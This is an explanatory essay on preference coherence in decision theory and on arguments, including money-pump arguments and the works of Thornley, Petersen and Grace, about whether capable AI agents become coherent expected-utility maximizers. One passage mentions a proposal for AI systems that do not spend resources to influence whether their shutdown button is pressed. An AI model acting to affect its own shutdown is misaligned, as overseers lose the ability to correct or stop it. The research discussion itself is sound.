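# Whether agents' preferences are coherent across domains, and how coherence arises

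## What it means for preferences to be coherent within one domain or across all

In decision theory and economics, an agent's preferences are coherent when a single scale of value can represent them. The agent can be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and tea over cocoa has coherent preferences among hot drinks. Assigning the drinks values of 3, 2 and 1 reproduces every choice. Preferences can be coherent within separate domains without being coherent across them. The same person may choose just as consistently among insurance policies, yet have no view, or conflicting views, on how much insurance cover a year's supply of tea is worth. The standard theory of rational choice describes agents whose preferences are coherent across all domains. Experiments usually offer choices of only one kind, such as foods or gambles,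 so they leave the rest of the agent's preferences untested.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, or to judge it better. An agent can choose an option it judges worse. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition identify preference with choice, while most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), think a preference is a judgement that explains choice.

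Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. Two conditions turn these comparisons into an ordering:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

For a finite set of options, an agent has a utility function exactly when it meets both conditions. A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. A cycle rules this out because no numbers can satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). If the agent meets both conditions, numbering the options in increasing order from worst to best gives a utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 2 and −7 represent the preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa as well as 3, 2 and 1 do.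 The agent need not have these numbers in its head or be seeking pleasure or money.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff is raised until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its value is 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

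The method works only if the agent's preferences over lotteries meet two more conditions. Let pA + (1−p)C stand for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same thing into both options leaves the preference between them alone.

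The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem joins these four conditions to a formula. Take a finite set of outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ, and let L and M be lotteries that yield outcome Oᵢ with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. An agent's preferences over all such lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢ u(Oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(Oᵢ).

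An agent that meets the four conditions chooses as if it maximized expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their chances. The proof follows the holiday example. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity ensures that, for every other outcome, there is a lottery between the best and worst that the agent finds equally good. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the outcome's utility. Independence allows each prize in a complicated lottery to be replaced with its equivalent gamble, which leaves one gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the original lottery's expected utility. The utility function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so if u works, au + b also works for any positive a.

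Independence is the condition people most famously violate. Maurice Allais devised the test in the 1950s. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, one option pays $2400 on every ticket, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in either option, many people choose the option with the $2500 prize, although the only change was to tickets on which the two options pay the same. No expected-utility function fits both choices, even though both fall within a single domain, money.

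### Choices under a budget

Besides using lotteries, economists look for a utility function by watching what someone buys as prices change and checking the purchases against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains GARP with two budgets of $8. Oranges cost $2 and apples $1 under the first budget, and the prices are swapped under the second.

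Suppose a shopper spends the full $8 on 3 oranges and 2 apples under the first budget, and on 2 oranges and 3 apples under the second. Under the first budget, $8 could also have bought 2 oranges and 4 apples, which is the second purchase plus an apple. If more fruit is better than less, the shopper's choice implies a preference for 3 oranges and 2 apples over 2 oranges and 3 apples. Under the second budget, $8 could also have bought 4 oranges and 2 apples, which is the first purchase plus an orange, so the same reasoning implies the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with fruit could have produced both purchases.

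A shopper who buys 6 apples and 1 orange when apples are cheap, and 1 apple and 6 oranges when oranges are cheap, is choosing consistently. The second bundle would have cost $13 at the first prices, more than the shopper spent, so not buying it then doesn't show that the shopper preferred the first.

With more than two budgets, contradictions can run through intermediate steps. Buying x reveals that x is at least as good as any y the agent could have afforded at the time, and these comparisons can form chains. GARP holds when no chain runs from x to some y that the agent bought at prices where x would have cost strictly less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced them. The Afriat index measures how severe violations are. It is the largest fraction of the budget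 at which the contradiction disappears when only bundles costing no more than that fraction count as rejected. For the inconsistent fruit buyer it is 0.875, because each rejected bundle cost $7 out of $8.

Katzen and colleagues ran the test on *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, using a high-quality and a medium-quality bacterium as the two goods. The worm's choices were consistent with utility maximization. They call this technical rationality, a property of the pattern of choices, and note that it neither assumes nor shows that the worm reasons. The experiment tested only choices between foods, although worms also face trade-offs between food and mates, and between food and safety from toxins.

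### Local and global coherence

A domain is a set of choices that share a setting or a kind of outcome, such as choices about food, insurance, or saving lives, or decisions made at work. An agent is locally coherent in a domain if some utility function reproduces its preferences among the options there, though the function may differ between domains. An agent is globally coherent if it can compare any two outcomes from different domains and a single utility function reproduces all its preferences, both within and across domains.

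Both definitions rest on completeness and transitivity, with continuity and independence added for agents that choose among lotteries. It helps to state which standard is being used, because someone who makes Allais's pair of choices can have a complete and transitive ranking of all four lotteries, and so be locally coherent about money by the weaker standard while failing the stronger one.

Global coherence implies local coherence, since a function that works everywhere works in each part. The converse fails, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem helps show why. Each domain's function has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Suppose an agent has a function f for food and a function g for insurance, and assume for simplicity that the two add. Then f + g, f + 10g and f + 0.1g all fit every choice the agent makes within either domain, but they imply very different exchange rates, meaning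 how much food the agent will give up for a unit of insurance. The multiplier on g sets that rate, and no amount of data from within the two domains can determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example in which two people rank three holidays identically, but one may find Cardiff a dream come true and the other the best of a bad lot.

An agent's preferences can be coherent within every domain but not across all of them. The agent may lack preferences between options from different domains, or those preferences may contradict one another or change with context.

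A preference gap is a pair of options between which the agent has neither a preference nor indifference. Gaps hardly arise if preference is just choice, since the agent must end up with one option or the other, but they are common if preference is judgement, especially between unlike things. Completeness, the absence of gaps, looks reasonable for a set of investment portfolios, but much less so when the options are two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Adding a small bonus to one option often distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever comes with an extra $10, while someone with a gap between them may still not prefer either.

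Gaps in preferences also differ in how one might close them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes gaps that reflection or better information would close in exactly one way from gaps that could close in several ways, with nothing yet to settle which. It also describes a third kind, where the agent cannot compare the options' advantages on a common scale. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

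Contradictory comparisons form cycles, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Cycles arise easily when different features decide different comparisons. In one well-known example, an agent chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. It prefers box 1 to box 2 for the red ball, finding the other colours equally attractive. It prefers box 2 to box 3 for the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for the blue. However, the agent's ranking of red balls is already intransitive, because it prefers red ball 1 to red ball 2 but finds red ball 3 exactly as good as each. Cycles can also span domains. If an agent has no cycles within domains, any cycle it does have must leave a domain and come back, which takes at least two comparisons across domains. A test confined to one domain, such as food, will therefore never find it.

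Changes in context can also make coherent preferences look incoherent. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Each pair comes up 30 times, and she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times each. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the choices from all three days are pooled.

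Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as incoherence. Suppose someone focuses on speed when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C. Larry Temkin sees no reason why the three judgments should be transitive. John Broome replies that the value of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. If the setting really changes the option, the description should include the setting, and the cycle disappears. This reply fits the adviser well, since the coffee shop really is a shorter walk on a Friday. But the same move could explain away any violation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about other cases. It is least persuasive when the agent can't name anything about the outcome that has changed. For example, many people say that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, yet they would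 cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

### Why a gap can be filled and a cycle cannot

Gaps and cycles both prevent a single utility function from representing an agent's preferences, but an agent can fix a gap by adding preferences, while it can fix a cycle only by giving one up. This rests on a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930. In the version in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), every strict partial order, meaning a transitive strict ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, can be extended to a total order by adding comparisons while keeping all the existing ones.

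An incomplete ranking of a finite set can be completed one pair at a time. The procedure takes an unranked pair x and y, places x above y, and then places everything at or above x above everything at or below y, as transitivity requires. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would require y to be above x already, and the pair was unranked. The procedure repeats until every pair is ranked. For infinite sets, *To Infinity and Beyond* relies on the compactness theorem of logic, by which a collection of conditions can all hold together if every finite subset of them can. Each finite subset involves only finitely many options, so the finite procedure shows that its conditions can hold together.

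If an agent ranks two options in each of two domains but makes no comparisons between the domains, there are six ways to merge the two rankings into one. With ten options in each domain, there are 184,756. While no scale of value fits preferences that contain a cycle, many can fit preferences with gaps, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

Szpilrajn's theorem covers agents whose existing preferences are already transitive. In 1976, Kotaro Suzumura found the necessary and sufficient condition for extending preferences to a complete and transitive ordering. As *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) states his result, such an extension exists if and only if no chain A₁ ≽ A₂ ≽ … ≽ Aₖ occurs alongside a strict preference for Aₖ over A₁. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has never compared A with C can meet this condition, even though their existing preferences are not transitive.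 If an agent is coherent within each domain, its preferences therefore have a complete and transitive extension across all domains unless its cross-domain comparisons create a cycle of this kind.

These theorems concern only order, so a completed ranking of lotteries could still violate continuity or independence. Richard Jeffrey's broader requirement, which most decision theorists accept, is that it should be possible to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without violating any condition of rationality. Decision theorists often represent such an agent with a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable way to fill the gaps. The agent has a settled preference where all the functions agree and a gap where they disagree.

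### An hour at two prices

An agent might value an hour of its time at $8 when shopping and $30 at work. It would drive an hour to another store to save $9 but not $7, and it would pay up to $30 to leave work an hour early. If m is its money and h its free hours, the function m + 8h reproduces all its shopping choices and m + 30h all its work choices. Each set of choices on its own would satisfy GARP.

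Now let someone offer both trades. The agent sells an hour for $9, since in the shopping domain an hour is worth only $8. It then buys an hour back for $29, since in the work domain an hour is worth $30. It has as many free hours as at the start and $20 less. Each trade left it $1 better off by the standard it was using at the time, and the two together left it $20 worse off by either standard. Written as comparisons between bundles of money and hours:

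- (m + 9, h − 1) ≻ (m, h), when shopping;
- (m − 20, h) ≻ (m + 9, h − 1), at work;
- (m, h) ≻ (m − 20, h), in both domains, because more money is better.

That is a cycle, so no single scale fits. Ten rounds cost $200.

A series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent but bad for it overall, is a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a stamp collector to show that a money pump requires two assumptions. The agent must be able to compare packages that combine money with the things traded, and it must still be willing to pay some positive sum for the next trade, however many it has already made. An agent that grows more careful as its savings shrink will eventually stop trading.

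Repeated losses also require someone who can trade with the agent in both domains, though bad luck could lead the agent into both trades in the same week. A store that offers discounts for long drives has no time off to sell, and an employer who sells time off at $29 doesn't learn how the buyer values an hour on Saturday. The hours must also be interchangeable. If an hour on Tuesday afternoon cannot replace the hour spent driving on Saturday, the agent has exchanged one good for a different one, and the description of the bundles was wrong. Whether the threat of being exploited by someone who can trade in both domains obliges an agent to be coherent is in dispute. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with a money-pump argument.

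Any common exchange rate would stop the loss. An agent that priced an hour at $15 everywhere would refuse both trades. At $8, it would sell an hour for $9 but refuse to buy one for $29. At $30, it would buy for $29 but refuse to sell for $9, so in neither case would it complete a round. The example gives no reason to prefer any of these rates. Both of the original prices may be accidents, since people's prices can be orderly even when they start from an arbitrary anchor.

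The same two valuations are harmless if they create a gap in the agent's preferences instead of a cycle. Suppose an agent uses both m + 8h and m + 30h in both settings and trades only when doing so increases both. It will sell an hour for more than $30 and buy one for less than $8. At prices in between, it has no settled preference and keeps what it has. It rejects both the $9 and the $29 trades, so it loses no money to the pump.

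### Telling inconsistency from noise

Real agents do not choose the same way every time, so one observed cycle of choices is weak evidence that their preferences are incoherent. Random utility models represent this variation by combining a fixed utility function u with an error ε that varies from one occasion to the next. The agent picks x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0.

Two classic versions assume different distributions for the error. In the model based on the work of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, errors are normally distributed, and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((u(x) − u(y))/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the error. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability is exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))). The two curves look much alike, and in both models the probability depends only on the difference in utility and rises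 with it.

This implies strong stochastic transitivity, which can be tested. If an agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, its rate of choosing x over z must be at least the larger of those two rates. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it choose x over z at least half the time.

Noisy choices can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences are coherent. Suppose three options have utilities 2, 1 and 0 in the Bradley–Terry model. The agent picks the better of two neighbouring options 73% of the time, and the best over the worst 88% of the time. If it chooses once from each pair, there is a 13% chance that its three choices form a cycle. An agent that tosses a coin for every pair produces a cycle only 25% of the time, so it looks transitive the other 75%. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) reach a similar conclusion about other random choice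 procedures, and warn that finding few cycles does not establish that an agent has a stable ordering and makes occasional mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to ask about each pair many times. In 1969 Amos Tversky gave people all ten pairs from a set of five gambles, 20 times each, and counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it in most trials. He tested for weak stochastic transitivity and reported violations. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the adviser with three classrooms also fails this test, though she is transitive at every moment. They propose the triangle inequality instead, which requires that the rate of choosing x over y, plus the rate of y over z, minus the rate of x over z, not exceed 1. Anyone who switches among transitive rankings satisfies it. The adviser just passes, at 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the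 time and A over C 70% of the time. She passes the weak test but fails the triangle inequality, because her sum is 1.1. With her first two rates, any mixture of transitive rankings would put A over C at least 80% of the time. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to Tversky's data and to those of more than 20 other studies, they found violations about as often as chance would produce them, roughly 5% of the time.

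That result is weaker evidence for transitivity than it may seem. An agent whose preferences are truly cyclic, but who errs one time in three, produces exactly the same choice rates as the first adviser and also passes the test, so choice rates alone cannot distinguish the two agents.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, therefore add response times. People take longer over close calls, which is also where they make errors, so a cycle that comes from noise should include at least one slow choice. They reanalysed two existing experiments with gambles. In one, the average participant violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and in 54% of these every choice was faster than that participant's median. In the other, the average was 47 of 306, and in 90% of these every choice was fast. Splitting choices into fast and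 slow would still misjudge an adviser who makes up her mind instantly every day, but the full method is stricter, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state that it also rules out agents who switch among transitive rankings. In the most common cycles, people repeatedly accepted a little less money for a little more certainty, but preferred the first gamble when comparing it directly with the last. If they are right, people's preferences are only partly coherent even among simple gambles.

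The sign of incoherence across domains is that the agent's majority choice flips between them. If the agent with two prices is repeatedly offered $20 for an hour, it will nearly always accept when shopping and nearly always refuse at work. With one utility function and errors equally likely to go either way, more noise pulls an acceptance rate towards one half but never past it. Greater carelessness at the office could therefore explain a drop from 95% in the store to 60% at work, but not a drop to 5%.

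## Whether avoiding exploitation requires coherence across all domains

An agent that sells an hour of its time for $9 in one setting and buys one back for $29 in another loses $20 whenever it does both. Writers on artificial intelligence have generalized from losses like this to an argument that capable agents will end up with one scale of value for everything. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the core of it as two premises and a conclusion:

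1. If an agent violates any axiom of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity or independence), someone could offer it a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.
2. Capable agents won't accept such trades, because the people who build them will put a lot of work into making them competent.
3. So capable agents will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

Expected utility theory covers every option an agent could face, so the conclusion amounts to global coherence. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherence theorems* describes the hoped-for result as showing that an agent whose behaviour fits no "consistent global preference ordering" must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

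### One price for everything

The best-known case for the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote in 2017 and posted in 2019. In one of its examples, Alice trades between different kinds of goods. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No single exchange rate fits all three trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange she got but accepted only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she gave up.

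The same reasoning applies to things people hesitate to price, such as lives. Suppose a hospital administrator is choosing among many ways to save lives, including a $1,000,000 liver transplant that saves one child and a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant but not the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. An administrator who wants to save as many people as possible, and wastes nothing, therefore acts as if he put a single dollar value on a life, at least when each option is small compared with his budget. The argument still applies if he values children's lives above old people's. Unless his choices fit some fixed ratio between the two values, he could rearrange his spending to save more people in one group and no fewer in the other.

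Money ties these choices together because the administrator can move it from one use to another. If a donor had given $1,000,000 that could be spent only on transplants, buying the liver would waste nothing, however cheap the dialysis machine was. When two domains have separate budgets, he can use different prices in each indefinitely, and no rearrangement of the spending would help. Even with a shared budget, avoiding waste in a single year requires only that some exchange rate fit that year's spending. An administrator with no settled view on how to weigh children against old people could use one ratio this year and another the next, and neither year's spending would be wasteful taken alone.

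Exploitation can also occur inside one domain. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, which is Allais's pattern. A coin toss will decide whether they get nothing or one of the first two options, and a switch sets which one. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch from the sure $1 million to the gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back. Yudkowsky calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not theorems themselves.

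### Paying in advance

An agent who foresaw the whole series of trades could avoid the usual money pump by refusing to start. Gustafsson accepts this in *Money-Pump Arguments*, but designs another pump that works on agents with foresight. It would exploit the agent who values an hour at $8 when shopping and $30 at work.

Suppose a dealer announces three offers in advance. On Friday morning, at work, the agent can pay $1 to make the dealer go away. If it refuses, it can pay $20 that afternoon to do the same. If it refuses again, the dealer will meet it at the store on Saturday and offer $9 for an hour. The agent reasons backwards from Saturday, when it would sell because an hour is worth only $8 to it at the store. At its workplace price, that sale is a loss of $21, so on Friday afternoon it would pay $20 to prevent the sale. On Friday morning it therefore pays $1 to avoid paying $20 later,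 although it could have refused all three offers and kept everything.

The dealer must be able to make offers to the agent in both domains, and the agent must know all the offers beforehand. Gustafsson requires the second condition because an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational. Most people shopping on Saturday do not know what trades they will face at work on Monday, so his argument does not cover most real losses between domains. He also does not assume that such schemes are likely. He thinks preferences that would force a sure loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational should not depend on luck. That may be right about rationality, but anyone predicting what agents will be like needs to know how often the situation arises.

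Not every axiom has a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. Gustafsson could find only something close to one for continuity, and Bales concludes that the first premise is false or at least unsupported. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second bar. The person can rank every combination of candy and risk, but no finite amount of candy makes up for any risk of death. Such an agent will pay the same penny to remove a risk of one in ten or one in a billion, but it gets some safety each time, so it never suffers a sure loss. An agent can therefore give one domain absolute priority over another and still be safe from money pumps.

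### What the theorems cover

Many writers have treated the first premise as a mathematical result. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems they cite and found that none supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem link a set of axioms to the existence of a utility function, but don't concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses from bets, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. For example, the chances it assigns to heads and tails must add up to 1. Cox's theorem is also about belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, since under it a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't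 apply to agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

One commenter replied that these are obviously theorems about coherence, and that hardly anyone believes a capable AI must satisfy the axioms perfectly. The commenter said an extremely powerful system could violate them in one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent who fails to maximize expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Even this claim requires a money pump against each axiom, and he thinks the pump against preference gaps fails.

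### How an agent with preference gaps escapes

Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and has a preference gap between the egg and its long-lost wedding album. A dollar more or less makes no difference to the gap. The pump has two steps:

1. Someone offers the album in exchange for the egg. The agent prefers neither, so it may accept.
2. The same person offers the egg back for the album plus $1. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so it may accept again.

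If the agent accepts both trades, it has paid $1 for an egg it already owned. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. At step 2, the agent remembers that it gave up the egg. The egg less a dollar is worse than the egg, so the agent keeps the album, which is neither better nor worse than what it started with.

The rule never makes such an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can see the trades coming. If it did, the agent would have turned down some X earlier, and the rule would now forbid Z, which is worse than X, and leave only Y, which is worse than Z. By transitivity, Y is also worse than X. Everything on offer would then be worse than X, so an agent with foresight would have taken X earlier.

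An agent with cyclic preferences has no such guarantee. After selling an hour for $9 at the store, the agent with two prices could follow the rule and refuse to buy one back for $29 at work, because buying would leave it $20 poorer than when it started. But at work it prefers to buy, so it can avoid the loss only by acting against a preference, while the owner of the egg only has to make a choice that its preferences leave open.

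Gustafsson has a stronger pump for gaps. The owner of the egg can pay $1 at once to end the dealings. If it refuses, it gets up to three more offers, each made only if it refuses the one before: pay $2 to end the dealings, swap the egg for the album, and swap the egg for the album less a dollar. A cautious agent foresees that it might accept the last offer and regret having refused the album, so it would take the album at the third step. At the second step, then, it would be choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might choose either. It pays $1 now because that avoids the risk of paying $2 later and gives up nothing it prefers to the egg less $1. Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. An agent that follows it will not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or take the album less a dollar after refusing the album, so it can turn down every offer and keep its egg.

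Gustafsson objects to such rules because the free egg, once gone, is a sunk cost, and only the options still available should guide the choice. Thornley replies that the argument about AI must instead assume that capable agents will in fact ignore what they have turned down. Agents with gaps have a good reason not to ignore it, since remembering protects them from the pump without making them worse off by their own preferences. Thornley's position is the stronger one for predicting behaviour. His rule does require memory, though, and when the gap lies between two domains, the agent has to remember in one domain what it turned down in the other. A company whose purchasing and personnel departments keep separate records could pay for the same thing twice without anyone noticing.

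### Missed gains, and whether the gaps last

An agent can also do badly by passing up sure gains. An agent that trades only when it comes out ahead at both $8 and $30 an hour is safe from the pump. But suppose someone offers it $20 for an hour and will then sell an hour back for $15. The agent refuses the first trade because it comes out behind at $30, so it misses a free $5. Thornley points out this weakness in rules that allow a trade only when the agent strictly prefers the result.

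Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed gains. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares all the plans open to it, rejects any with a worse result than another, and picks any of the rest. At each later choice, it also rejects plans that are worse than one that was available earlier. In the example, the possible results are no change, $20 more with an hour less, and $5 more with the same hours. Gaining $5 with the same hours is better than no change, so the agent sells the hour and then either keeps the $20 or buys the hour back. Petersen's proofs cover choices under both certainty and uncertainty. They require only Suzumura's condition that no chain of preferences leads back to something strictly worse, which is weaker than transitivity.

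Agents that are coherent within each domain and simply have no exchange rate between domains can therefore avoid every sure loss without acquiring one.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that the gaps would survive in practice. He argued that once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences in favour of that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that does not show it prefers hay, and the next day it may walk to the water. Petersen also proves that when an agent discovers new options as it goes, its earlier choices have a limited effect on later ones. Suppose the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups. In decisions without chance events, it can then always choose arbitrarily among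 at least as many options as there are groups, so an agent with three domains and gaps only between them will always have at least three such options.

The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that will not spend resources to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. For that purpose, Wentworth wants a gap that shows up in what the system does over time, not only in what it was free to do at the start. The disagreement matters much less for avoiding exploitation, since the agent suffers no sure loss on either view. Bales takes a third position, treating preferences purely as dispositions to choose. He suspects that the money pump against gaps succeeds on this account, but does not develop the argument.

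Preference gaps are harder to maintain when an agent chooses between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' contents, so it seems free to take either. Yet the left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, a 2025 article defending that principle, argues that the agent must prefer the left box. An agent that accepts this can keep its gap between egg and album, but it has to compare the boxes' overall chances as well as their contents under each outcome of the toss.

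### Whether any behaviour counts as coherent

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah argued that even if capable agents do maximize expected utility, we cannot infer from this how they will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the point with a creature that lies twitching on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. Likewise, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because they wanted the trip.

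Broome includes the setting in an option's description. The objection takes this to its limit by arguing that if outcomes are whole histories, every sequence of choices is coherent. Gustafsson limits the descriptions by treating two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. This keeps the axioms from being empty, but someone then has to judge which differences it is rational to care about, and that judgment cannot be derived from the axioms alone.

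The agent with two prices could likewise count Saturday and weekday hours as different goods. *One path to coherence* describes this as a general way out of a cycle. If an agent makes its preferences conditional on the situation, they satisfy the axioms without any change in its behaviour. But the agent with two prices still loses $20 a round, and in a population of such agents, those that keep their resources will tend to survive and control more.

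Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter without making any behaviour impossible, since it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, regardless of which preferences an observer could attribute to it. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $2 more to one that includes morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. It is now paying $6 a week for a membership with morning classes it can't attend. The assistant may just like agreeing to things, in which case nothing is wrong. But if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, and its behaviour will change if it acts on that reason.

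### Three sources of pressure

Grace describes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could change agents. An agent may reform its own preferences, the process that produces it (deliberate design or selection for success) may favour coherent versions, and coherent agents may outcompete the others. Each effect is weaker when preferences are inconsistent only between domains.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to make its preferences coherent. The agent must be able to detect the problem, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent towards coherence, and the agent must be able to change its preferences. An agent that prices the same thing differently in two domains will probably fail the first condition if the two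 prices never come up in the same decision. If trades across the two domains are rare, it will fail the second too.

Designers face a similar difficulty, because an assistant tested separately on shopping and scheduling can seem flawless at both. They are more likely to notice when the assistant's prices clash with their own. In an example of Grace's, an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its preferences about Tuesday balls and other balls are consistent, so it has no reason of its own to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better. The owner therefore has a reason to correct the AI even though it is coherent by itself.

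Incoherence puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage only when it causes actual losses, and only in proportion to their size. If an agent never faces a trade between domains, a rival that values things consistently across domains has no advantage over it. Grace does not claim to know how strong any of these pressures is. She observes that humans still show Allais's pattern after hundreds of thousands of years, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

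### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to change

It is also unclear why an incoherent agent should want to become more coherent by its own standards. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can sell four apples at $1 each and use the $4 to buy two back at $2 each, and it is indifferent at every step. Four apples are therefore worth the same to it as two. Similar trades connect any combination of money and apples to any other, and bread can be included if the agent also prices it in dollars. If the agent values all these combinations equally, losing two apples gives it no reason to change its preferences. AI Impacts raises the corresponding problem for cyclic preferences. An agent could conclude that losing money is good, since the loss consists of trades that were each good, rather than that its preferences need fixing. *One path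 to coherence* adds that if the agent's own preferences supplied a correct way to break the cycle, it would not have had the cycle in the first place.

An agent that is coherent within each domain is in a better position. The agent with two prices for an hour ends a full round of trades $20 worse off by either price, so it has a reason to stop whichever price it uses. Only the trade that counts as the mistake depends on the price. By the shopping price, selling the hour gained $1 and buying it back lost $21, while by the workplace price, the sale lost $21 and the purchase gained $1. Using either price in both domains would fix the problem, so the agent knows that it should change one of its prices but not which one.

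### What the inconsistency costs, and what it costs to remove

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes both trades. Suppose it does so once a year. If working out a single price takes ten hours of thought, that time is worth $80 even at the lower valuation, which equals four years of losses from the trades.

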